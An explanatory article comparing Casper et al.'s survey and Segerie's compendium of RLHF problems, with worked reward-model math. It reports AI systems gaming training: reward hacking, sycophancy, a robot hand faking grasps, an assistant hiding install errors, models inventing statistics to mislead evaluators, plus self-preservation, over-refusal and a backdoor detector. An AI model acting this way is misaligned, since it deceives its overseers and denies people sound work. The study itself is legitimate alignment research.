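# Two catalogs of the problems with RLHF: Casper et al. and Segerie's compendium

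## What are the two lists, and what method do they criticize?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. By 2023 it was the standard last stage in making a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A language model first learned to predict what comes next in web text, and RLHF then made it helpful and mostly polite. Two catalogs of the method's problems came out that year. In January Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend (AI alignment), posted his *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023) on the forum LessWrong. In July *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) covered many of the same problems in an academic survey of more than 250 papers. Segerie is one of the survey's 32 authors.

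Many entries on both lists each concern one part of RLHF, and they are hard to understand without knowing how the parts fit together.

### The three steps

Casper and colleagues break RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy. Developers repeat these steps several times or run them in parallel.

Collecting feedback starts with a base model, usually one already trained to continue web text. The model produces outputs, and people called evaluators judge them. An evaluator could score each output, but more often picks the better of two answers to the same request, because consistent comparisons are much easier to make than consistent scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found this with clips of behavior in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that popularized the present form of RLHF.

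Next comes the reward model. Training takes far more judgments than any staff could supply, so a second model learns to predict what the evaluators would say and then scores outputs in their place. (Christiano and colleagues put the saving in human input at a factor of roughly a thousand.) In the survey's notation, fitting the reward model means finding the parameters φ that make this quantity as small as possible:

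`L(D, φ) = Σᵢ ℓ( r_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + λ_r(φ)`

D is the dataset of n examples xᵢ, each with its feedback yᵢ. When the feedback is a comparison, one example is a pair of answers. The parameters φ are the reward model's adjustable numbers, and r_φ(xᵢ) is its output for example i with those parameters. The loss ℓ measures how badly that output fits the feedback, and Σᵢ adds up the losses over all n examples. The last term, λ_r(φ), is a regularizer, a penalty on the parameters that discourages the reward model from memorizing its data.

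In the third step the evaluators drop out and the reward model takes over. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. It produces an output, receives a score, and shifts its probabilities toward whatever scored well. The aim is to find new parameters that make this quantity as large as possible:

`R(θ_new) = E[ r_φ(x) + λ_p(θ, θ_new, x) ],  with x drawn from π_θnew`

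Here θ stands for the base model's parameters and θ_new for the parameters after training. The policy with the new parameters is π_θnew, x is an output it produces, and E means the average over such outputs. The reward model from the second step gives the score r_φ(x). The term λ_p is another regularizer. In language models, it is normally a penalty for moving far from the base model's probabilities, usually called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

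### One comparison, worked through

Suppose an evaluator reads answers A and B to the same question and prefers A. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players: the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. If the reward model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B, then

`P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))`

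This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to both scores would change nothing.

The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. A reward model that starts with equal scores has a loss of 0.69 on this pair. At a difference of 1 the loss is 0.31, so training raises r_A and lowers r_B. With only one comparison to fit and no regularizer, the gap would keep widening forever. In practice, it stops widening mostly because evaluators disagree. If 73 of 100 evaluators chose A and 27 chose B, the total loss is lowest when the difference is almost exactly 1. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the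 time, which would lower the predicted probability of choosing A at this difference from 73% to 71%.

Suppose the policy can answer only A or B, the base model gives each a probability of 50%, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. The average reward then equals the probability of A, so training raises that probability, and without a regularizer nothing stops it from reaching 100%. The model then always answers A, even though 27 in 100 evaluators did not prefer A. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, called this distribution collapse. They pointed out that plain reward maximization would put all the probability on the top-scoring output even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

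The KL penalty changes the sum. From the score of each output x it subtracts β · log( π_new(x) / π_base(x) ), where π_new(x) and π_base(x) are the probabilities of x under the new policy and the base model, and β is a constant that the developer picks. An output that has become much more probable than it was in the base model therefore costs more. Korbak and colleagues showed that the best policy under this rule has a simple form:

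`π*(x) = π_base(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z`

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In their reading, the base model is a prior belief about what to write, the reward is evidence, and training is an approximate Bayesian update of one by the other. Putting the example into the formula gives these probabilities of answer A:

| β (price of moving) | Base model gives A 50% | Base model gives A 10% |
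|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

(The 73% turns up again only because the starting odds are even and β is 1.)

A third answer, C, shows more clearly what the penalty restrains. Suppose C is gibberish that the base model would produce one time in a million, and the reward model, which was not trained on anything like it, mistakenly scores it at 5. Without a penalty, the policy would end up producing only C. If A and B are equally likely under the base model, a policy with β at 1 produces C less than once in ten thousand times. With β at 0.2, it produces C 99.9% of the time. So the penalty protects against the reward model's errors only if β is high enough, and a high β also keeps the policy from learning much about A and B.

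Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without the penalty often learn to output nonsense, something like answer C. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, who applied RLHF to the language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and partly to keep the outputs varied. Nobody has a principled way to set β, though, and Segerie lists this among his problems, saying the choice "feels arbitrary". The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the training once the policy has moved a set distance. At the same distance, the penalty produces a higher score from the reward model but no improvement in what the score is supposed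 to measure.

### Why developers adopted it

The standard illustration of RLHF, which Segerie also uses, is teaching a simple simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes the backflip as easy to judge but hard to specify. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices were enough to train the robot. They took less than an hour of the person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, using quantities such as backward rotation and height. The robot trained with that formula did flip, but by their own account much less elegantly.

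The backflip is anecdotal evidence, since it is a single trick and the researchers themselves gave the feedback and judged the elegance of the result. The same paper also reports that on eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the tasks' true reward. The backflip illustrates the general argument for RLHF, which is that people can often recognize good work that they could neither demonstrate nor define. The argument holds only as long as people can recognize good work.

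Language fits the description well, since nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to make GPT-2 continue stories in a chosen style, and evaluators preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time. OpenAI gave a larger demonstration in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The company hired 40 contractors to write model answers and rank outputs, and trained versions of GPT-3 on the results. The contractors preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result is a strong argument for RLHF to a company with a product to sell. Segerie also acknowledges the method's success, observing that politeness is complex and fragile, yet developers managed to build it roughly into ChatGPT.

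Leading developers still pay for human ratings, but their own documents don't specify how much of their training depends on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of crowd workers and names a written constitution as the standard for the model's behavior. It doesn't specify how much of the training used human ratings, AI feedback (ratings that an AI system produces, often from written principles) or tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra includes "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the places where the company improved alignment, which could equally mean grading by humans or by automated systems.

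### Where the lists came from

Segerie wrote his post to sort out his own thinking. Its "Problem 0" is that RLHF is confusing. He says junior alignment researchers, himself included, had taken it for a fairly good way to give an AI system the right objective. The post then lists twenty numbered problems in six groups, most of them described in a few sentences. The material comes largely from forum posts and comments, often quoted directly, along with some papers and Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. At the top, Segerie describes the post as a distillation of this material and says its arrangement is "not the best organization". He says he would have liked to reduce everything to two or three main problems but was too confused to do it.

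Segerie wrote for other people working on alignment and asked what stands between RLHF and a method that would be safe for far more capable systems. He set aside whether research on RLHF does the world good or harm. He borrowed the researcher Davidad's distinction between "vanilla" RLHF, which is the method used alone, roughly as in the first ChatGPT, and "broadly construed" RLHF, which is one building block in a larger plan. The twenty problems are criticisms of the vanilla version, and a larger plan would have to address them. Segerie doesn't endorse all twenty equally. Most groups of problems end with a paragraph of his own opinion, where he calls several of them low priority or unrealistic.

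The survey is a more conventional piece of work, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Casper and Davies led the writing, 25 others contributed to writing and planning, and five more senior researchers advised. Most were at universities, including MIT, Berkeley, Harvard, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, and none listed an affiliation with a company then training leading language models. This affected what they could know, because research and product teams, they write, already knew about many of RLHF's shortcomings but little of that knowledge was public. Casper and colleagues wanted to make it common knowledge for practitioners in industry and to point researchers to open questions. They also added a list, for policymakers and auditors, of details that developers should disclose about their training.

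The survey by Casper et al. covers 23 problems, grouped by the three steps of RLHF, with a short extra group for problems with training the reward model and the policy together. It labels each problem "tractable" if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and "fundamental" otherwise. The survey focuses on RLHF as a practical tool for the language models of its time, so it has less about hypothetical future systems than Segerie's post.

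The two documents are closely related, so where their lists agree, the agreement is not independent confirmation. Casper has said that the team paid particular attention to Segerie's post when designing the paper. When a reader commented that the post was great but not as polished as it should be, Segerie replied with a link to the survey as "the polished version". The survey is better supported, since it ties most of its problems to published experiments or proofs, while the post often has only a quoted comment. Another reader had complained that Segerie did not systematically give the severity, likelihood and evidence for each problem. The survey supplies much of that evidence, but it does not rank the problems by severity or likelihood either.

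## Which problems do they list, and which do they say RLHF cannot solve?

Casper and colleagues call 13 of the survey's 23 problems tractable and the other 10 fundamental. They give a short reason for each label in an appendix, where they concede that five are marginal. An asterisk marks those five below.

| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative evaluators and getting good work from them is hard; some evaluators have harmful biases; a malicious evaluator can poison the data; people make simple mistakes*; evaluators may not see everything that matters; the choice of examples can introduce bias | People cannot judge difficult work well; models can mislead evaluators; better data costs more; richer kinds of feedback take more effort |
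| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | A reward function describes even one person's values badly*; one reward function cannot represent a diverse society; a reward model can learn the wrong thing from correct data*; optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is still hard to do well; attackers can find inputs that make the policy misbehave*; the base model passes on its biases; training narrows the range of outputs (mode collapse) | A policy can fail in new situations even if every reward in training was correct*; optimal policies tend to seek power |
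| Both models together | Each model changes the data that the other depends on; using feedback efficiently is hard to balance against over-optimization | None |

Reward hacking means getting a high score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that it should be expected by default under mild conditions, and experiments in which more capable agents did more of it. A separate entry, about new situations, concerns a policy whose rewards were all correct. If the intended goal always coincided with another goal during training, the policy may have learned to pursue the other goal, and nobody will notice until a situation arises in which the two differ.

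The first problem with training both models together is that errors can become permanent. If the reward model overrates some feature of an answer, the policy produces more of it, and the feature becomes more common in the next batch of feedback. A feature that the reward model underrates gradually disappears from the outputs. Evaluators then have no examples of it to praise, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

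### The test for "fundamental"

A problem is fundamental if solving it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better practice can make such a problem milder, but developers have to avoid RLHF or add other safety measures to deal with what remains of it. The preprint twice says the opposite, that RLHF "could" fully address the fundamental problems. This is evidently a typo for "could not", because the discussion section says that they "cannot be fully solved by RLHF".

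Two of the ten entries fit the test well. The first is that people cannot judge difficult work. Casper and colleagues argue that because human intelligence is limited, people can't be expected to evaluate a superhuman model on complex tasks, and a solution would have to stop using human feedback the way RLHF does. The problem also occurs with models that aren't superhuman. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) that the survey cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The second entry is that a model can mislead its evaluators. Casper and colleagues argue that human fallibility can't be fully overcome, especially when training rewards the policy for exploiting it.

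The remaining eight fit less well. Two of the marginal ones arise because a finite sample can never cover an infinite range of situations, which is a limit of machine learning in general. The two about cost and effort are fundamental because good data takes work, which is true of any method that learns from people. Power is useful to agents whatever their reward is. Casper and colleagues call the label "trivial" for the diverse-society problem, which they attribute to AI alignment itself rather than to RLHF. A developer who replaced RLHF with another way of learning from people would probably still face most of the ten. It is therefore safest to read "fundamental" as meaning that better RLHF won't remove the problem, without implying that another method would.

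Calling some of the problems tractable looks optimistic. Casper and colleagues say robust training methods can address attacks on the policy, but that guaranteed robustness against realistic attackers has so far been intractable. They count missing information as tractable because developers can show evaluators everything the policy saw, but they also note that a person short of time or attention may as well not have the information. When the policy has read ten thousand pages, this becomes the fundamental problem of evaluating difficult work.

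Testing the reward model has a similar weakness. The proposed remedy is thorough and expensive evaluation, but the usual method is to train a policy on the reward model and ask people whether they like the results. This relies on the same human approval that the reward model learned from, so it will tend to miss the same errors. Public tests that measure how often a reward model picks the answer people preferred are cheaper, but in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls accuracy on them "a proxy for a proxy".

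### What a comparison leaves out

The entry on kinds of feedback gives an example of how comparisons go wrong. Evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. So they prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though their valuations of B average 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model best fits these choices by scoring A about 0.41 higher than B, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and training then pushes the policy toward A.

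Raising B's value from 10 to 1,000 would change nothing, because a comparison records which action won and not by how much. And if B's merits were there every time and evaluators simply missed them, B was worth 10 all along. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons produce policies with a high median performance instead of a high average. (The median valuation is 1 for A and 0 for B.)

Numerical scores would have shown the difference in this example, but they are less consistent than comparisons and shift with the order in which people see the examples. Labels fail when the right one isn't among the options, and corrections need a skilled evaluator. Written comments carry the most information per judgment, but turning imprecise language into a reward is hard. The survey calls this trade-off between the richness and efficiency of feedback fundamental.

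### Fitting one function to people who disagree

The evaluators in the example missed something, but evaluators who notice the same things often still want different things. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known RLHF projects, measured between pairs of evaluators or between evaluators and researchers. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. If every question were equally contested, 63% agreement between evaluators would put about three quarters of them on the majority side, and 77% would put about 87% there.

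Standard RLHF treats this disagreement as noise. Suppose 100 evaluators each choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time. Their pooled choices look the same as those of 60 people who always want A and 40 who always want B, so the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B in both cases. That is reasonable for the first group, but in the second, 40 people consistently get the answer they don't want. Casper and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that comparisons without further context cannot reveal a mixture of different reward functions.

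Developers can add some of that context by recording who made which choice. They can then model evaluators separately, fit models to individuals or use better rules for combining preferences. None of these methods settles what a single system should do when groups want opposite things. The survey compares this problem to democracy, which doesn't reconcile everyone's preferences either but tends to be more acceptable than the alternatives. The choice of evaluators also matters. About half of the evaluators for OpenAI's instruction-following models were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. OpenAI also chose evaluators partly for their agreement with its researchers, so a high agreement rate is less reassuring.

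Even one person's preferences may not fit a reward function, because they depend on context and change over time. *Lecture 8* traces the idea of a single measure of human wants back through Bentham to a 1662 logic textbook. Casper and colleagues call their label for this problem marginal, since better models of people would help.

### Segerie's twenty points

In the *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, Segerie says how serious he thinks the problems are throughout his comments on the six groups, but he has no equivalent of the tractable/fundamental test.

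| Group | Numbered problems | Segerie's view in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are not yet robust | 1. Simple failures; 2. mode collapse; 3. the need for regularization | 1 is among the most severe problems but will probably fade |
| Incentives from reinforcement learning | 4. More goal-directed behavior; 5. self-preservation and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear); 6. an incentive to deceive; 7. opaque reasoning; 8. faster growth of capabilities | Unsure about 4; 5 and 6 are potential issues; 7 is speculative; 8 feels important but is not central |
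| Human feedback | 9. The amount of feedback needed; 10. fallible evaluators; 11. a model of people's judgments in place of people; 12. oversight at scale | 9 is not significant yet; AI feedback may solve all four |
| Superficial alignment | 13. Bad behavior survives underneath; 14. training passes through dangerous behavior; 15. RLHF is a process and not a specification; 16. anyone with the model's weights can retrain it to misbehave | 13, 15 and 16 are low priority; 16 is also a bit unrealistic |
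| The strawberry problem | 17. Directing a capable system at a chosen goal; 18. corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Not very worried about corrigibility for now |
| Generalization | 19. The leap to new and dangerous situations; 20. capabilities that generalize further than alignment | Both plausible, 20 more tentatively |

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, a thought experiment, an AI system must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. The system needs great capability to copy the cells and corrigibility to stop afterwards. A reader, momom2, who was applying to be Segerie's intern, objected that it was unfair to blame RLHF for not solving a problem nobody designed it to solve. Segerie had partly conceded this when he introduced the last two groups of problems, writing that no technique then applied to language models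 solved either the strawberry problem or generalization.

The survey lists similar problems for most of the first three groups. It adds data poisoning, unrepresentative evaluators, disagreement between people, and the joint training of the reward model and the policy. Segerie doesn't discuss whose preferences should count when people disagree, which is a large omission in a list about human feedback.

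The two documents differ on cost. Segerie estimated that the feedback for ChatGPT had cost about $1 million, a low price for OpenAI, but he worried that more advanced systems would need more complex data and that qualified evaluators would run out. His figure fits the range in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which puts the cost of good preference data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Casper and colleagues call the trade-off between cost and quality fundamental at any budget. Their example is long conversations, which take longer to judge, so developers collect fewer of them and RLHF works less well on them.

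Segerie expected simple failures to disappear as systems became more capable and engineers worked on them, though not with high confidence. This happened with at least one failure, chatbots' refusal of harmless requests such as how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program), which was notorious in 2023. Lambert says that this "faded very fast as a story" and blames it more on an overly cautious period of development than on the algorithm. It supports the prediction only modestly, because Segerie was most bothered by prompt injections, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Casper et al. list these with other attacks on the policy, and in that entry they admit that guaranteed robustness has been out of reach.

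### The wedding parties and mode collapse

Point 4 is based on a story from Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper. OpenAI over-optimized a language model with a reward for positive sentiment, and the model steered every prompt toward a wedding party. Segerie writes that training had shaped it to maximize reward "by any means necessary". He takes this as weak evidence that models may play "the training game", meaning they understand they are in training and deliberately do whatever scores well.

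Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected under the post that the conclusion doesn't follow. The model nearly always brings up weddings, but reinforcement learning would produce that even in a model with no concept of reward. Text about weddings scored well, so training made it more likely, until the model wrote about little else. Segerie's own comments on point 4 are similar. He suspects that such cases are only problems of repetition or lack of variety, and says he would need to see training strengthen a tendency that was bad in itself before he worried more.

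Both lists include mode collapse, a lack of variety in a model's outputs. Segerie expects reinforcement learning to cause it. Casper and colleagues say more cautiously that reinforcement learning "contributes" to it, and cite several experiments in which RLHF made outputs less diverse. They also cite OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence in its answers a less reliable guide to whether they were right. Some narrowing is desirable, since a model that is 90% sure the answer is yes should always say "probably", rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth. But if a user asks for stories about doctors, the doctors shouldn't all be men.

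Later work supports the claim that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after RLHF, where both had already had supervised training on example answers. The RLHF models gave much less varied outputs, although they handled unfamiliar inputs better. Other training can also reduce variety. Some of the best-known early examples of mode collapse came from an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues label the problem tractable because developers who want variety can train toward a spread of outputs instead of the single highest score.

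### What ChatGPT's obedience shows

Segerie was relaxed about corrigibility because he had seen no sign of ChatGPT resisting correction. He thought a robot with the same cognitive performance would be easy to train to accept shutdown. Charlie Steiner replied that this was false, because whether a program is an agent depends on the environment it acts in. ChatGPT steers text but does nothing in the physical world. A robot with exactly the same abilities would move its body in ways that encoded text. A robot as good at getting around the world as ChatGPT is at writing would be a different system and could have problems that never came up in ChatGPT.

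Segerie accepted most of this but still didn't see why training a robot to shut down on request wouldn't work. His point is reasonable for a robot that has no strong reason to stay on. Steiner objects that the behavior of a chatbot with nothing to lose by being switched off isn't evidence of how a system with plans would behave.

### Can an AI system give the feedback instead?

The lists conflict most sharply over AI feedback, though Segerie is named as an author on both. In the *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, he suggests that AI feedback may solve all four of the problems with human feedback. Developers would write a set of principles. An AI system would generate answers, revise them and choose the best ones by reasoning from the principles. A reward model would learn from those choices, and training would continue as in RLHF.

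This would help with the amount of feedback and with oversight at scale, but it is harder to see how it would solve point 11, that a reward model is only a stand-in for people, since the AI system's choices are a stand-in too. momom2 doubted that point 11 was a problem at all, because direct human feedback might be no better than a good model of it. Someone also has to write the principles. *AI Alignment through RLHF* (2024), a critique of both human and AI feedback, quotes Askell and colleagues, who said in 2021 that they chose the criteria "helpful, honest, and harmless" because they were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what people want from an aligned system.

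Six months after Segerie's post, Casper et al. concluded that AI feedback cannot be a comprehensive solution, because someone must first make sure the AI giving the feedback is aligned. A reader with the username Closed Limelike Curves had made the same objection to Segerie, calling the idea of having an unaligned system grade itself "quite possibly the worst alignment plan I've ever heard".

Casper and colleagues also cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 46% and 22% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence against AI feedback than they look, because people agree with each other only 63% to 77% of the time, and so disagree 23% to 37% of the time. Two of the three AI systems therefore differed from people less than people differ among themselves, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were not the same. The survey also gives a better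 reason for caution, which is that AI systems can share failures that people don't have, such as falling for the same adversarial input. Errors partly cancel out when ten people each misjudge a different answer, but not when ten copies of one model all make the same mistake. The survey leaves open whether AI feedback can safely supplement human feedback.

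## How can training on human approval reward deception and hide failures?

In RLHF, an answer's score depends on what evaluators would think of it, which usually reflects how good it is. But when evaluators miss an error, the flawed answer scores as well as a correct one, so training does not discourage the error. Sometimes the error even makes the answer more attractive, as when a made-up statistic seems to settle a question. The flawed answer then scores higher than an honest one, and training makes answers like it more common.

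A model can deceive people without intending to, and much of the research on this problem uses "deception" in this broad sense. Casper and colleagues describe one way it could happen. Suppose that in the base model's text, confident answers are more often correct. The reward model learns to reward confidence, and the policy learns to sound confident even when it is wrong, so people come away with false beliefs.

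An invented example shows how training on human approval can hide failures. A model makes 100 errors on a set of tasks, and evaluators can see only 50 of them. Training removes 45 of the visible errors and 5 hidden ones that happened to have the same causes. In a variation, the model still makes 20 of those 45 errors but has learned to disguise them.

| | Before training | After, with all 45 fixed | After, with 20 of the 45 disguised |
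|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden errors | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Hidden share | 50% | 90% | 93% |

With all 45 errors fixed, the model is better: it makes half as many errors in total and slightly fewer hidden ones. But the evaluators see a 90% improvement when the true improvement is 50%, and the number of hidden errors for every visible one has risen from one to nine. In the last column, the model has more hidden errors than it started with, yet the evaluators see the same 90% improvement, so they can't use their ratings to distinguish the two cases.

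### How the two lists put it

Casper and colleagues state the stronger version. They call misled evaluators a fundamental problem and warn in their closing discussion that many of RLHF's failures "will actively tend to be ones that humans struggle to notice". The word "actively" implies that training favors such failures, as in the last column, and doesn't merely leave some behind. Their warning about testing reward models with the same human approval that trained them also applies here, because such a test would confirm the 90% improvement. They want developers to disclose, among other things, an assessment of whether the policy can deceive a person.

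Point 6 of Segerie's *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes Charlie Steiner's remark that RLHF leads to whatever behavior wins people's approval, including deception. Steiner argues that approval would be a fine target if people made no systematic mistakes and never found a lie more convincing than the truth. His objection applies to any method that relies on sound human judgment, and he also raises it against two other proposals for supervising AI systems. These are debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who has the help of earlier versions of the model. He thinks it is reasonable to study how to prevent deception separately, but not to keep an objective that rewards it.

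Segerie calls this a "potential issue" and doesn't go on to say that deception would make failures harder to find. His remarks about hiding are scattered over three other entries:

- Problem 0 complains that RLHF "distracts people from the core issues", which concerns researchers' attention more than models' behavior.
- Point 7 is that reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning opaque. A model trained only to predict text has to work through a hard task in writing, where people can read the steps, and RLHF might teach it to get around this. Segerie calls the idea speculative and expects trouble only in advanced systems with scratchpads and long-term memory.
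- Point 13 is that bad behavior survives underneath. In a footnote he suspects that training mainly changes a network's upper layers, and gives the example of the chatbot Sparrow, whose developers retrained only the upper 16. He rates the point low priority.

Training on human approval could also remove warning shots, which are early, visible failures that alert people to a danger before a worse one occurs. If people learn about a model's faults mostly from the ones they can see, a method that removes those first also removes the evidence that would worry them. Neither list develops this argument, though the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have argued about whether RLHF covers up problems. A reader replied to Steiner that people will eventually spot and fix any failure that leaves them alive and in charge. That may be right, but it depends on the failure becoming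 visible while there is still time to fix it.

### The robot hand

Both lists use the same case but classify it differently. In an early RLHF experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Segerie lists this under point 6 as an example of incentivized deception. Casper and colleagues put it under partial observability, the problem that evaluators may not see everything that matters, and call that problem tractable.

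The right fix depends on how the failure is classified. If evaluators lack a view they need, developers can supply it, and OpenAI's researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. If the problem is that people can be fooled, a better view may fix one case, but the model can still learn to fool them in another way. The survey's classification seems right for the hand, because anyone who saw the scene from the side would have known at once that the hand was empty. But an evaluator may have the whole of a long document and still miss the flaw in a false argument about it.

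Segerie's use of the case is also defensible. The reward favored a false appearance, and the policy learned to produce it. The policy almost certainly had no representation of a camera or a viewer, so the case is a good example of how little sophistication is needed to produce a false appearance.

### What follows when evaluators see only part

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case of missing information mathematically. In its model, the policy sees everything, while the evaluator sees only part of what happens and guesses the rest. G is the true value of a course of events, and G_obs is the value the evaluator would expect from the visible part. J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs under a policy. Ordinary RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, maximizes J_obs when it should maximize J.

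Lang and colleagues define two errors for each course of events:

`E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)` (the evaluator overestimates)

`E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)` (the evaluator underestimates)

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to another policy if the evaluator overestimates it more on average and also rates it higher. It shows "overjustification" if the evaluator underestimates it less but it actually performs worse. A student overjustifies, for example, by spending the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

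Their main theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the one that looks best, where neither is optimal by the other's standard. It assumes that what the evaluator sees follows from events without any randomness. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

`J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻`

Switching from the policy that is best to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

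Their example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log has no message about a package, either the assistant never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the failure. Suppose, with invented values, that a visible failure is worth −5, no attempt 0 and a hidden failure −6. An evaluator who thinks a blank log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure will value it at −0.6. That is higher than −5, so training teaches the assistant to hide its failures, even though a hidden failure is the worst of the three outcomes. Training favors leaving the error visible only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%.

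Lang and colleagues tried to correct for this by modeling what the evaluator doesn't know, in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck according to the researchers. They also proved that a limit can remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no amount of feedback on logs can reveal how the evaluator would value the two cases separately. The survey's "tractable" label for partial observability therefore holds when developers can show people more, but may not when they can only interpret the same feedback better.

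The evaluators in these simulations were synthetic, so the results show that the incentive exists under the stated assumptions, but not how strongly it affects real models trained on real people's judgments.

### Do trained models mislead real people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small language model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and to argue for its answer. They trained another to write programs. Then they paid people to judge outputs from before and after training without saying which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

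For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models trained on human judgments, one on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot comparisons. For programming they had too few human judgments, so they automatically rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Its results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59, against 0.63).

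| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted | People's overall error rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two automatic tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Training hardly improved the models' correctness, yet people approved of them more. In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss after training. They were putting in no less effort, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

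Changes in the models' outputs explain this. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical, while the later ones included convincing statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on their own simple tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

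They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. This may be because the planted behavior leaves a distinct trace inside the network, while a general tendency to write persuasively does not.

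For a while this looked like the direct confirmation that the 2023 lists had lacked. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering half. The training program had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the story, so they couldn't check the policy's answers. Under these conditions, the policy could learn little besides persuasiveness.

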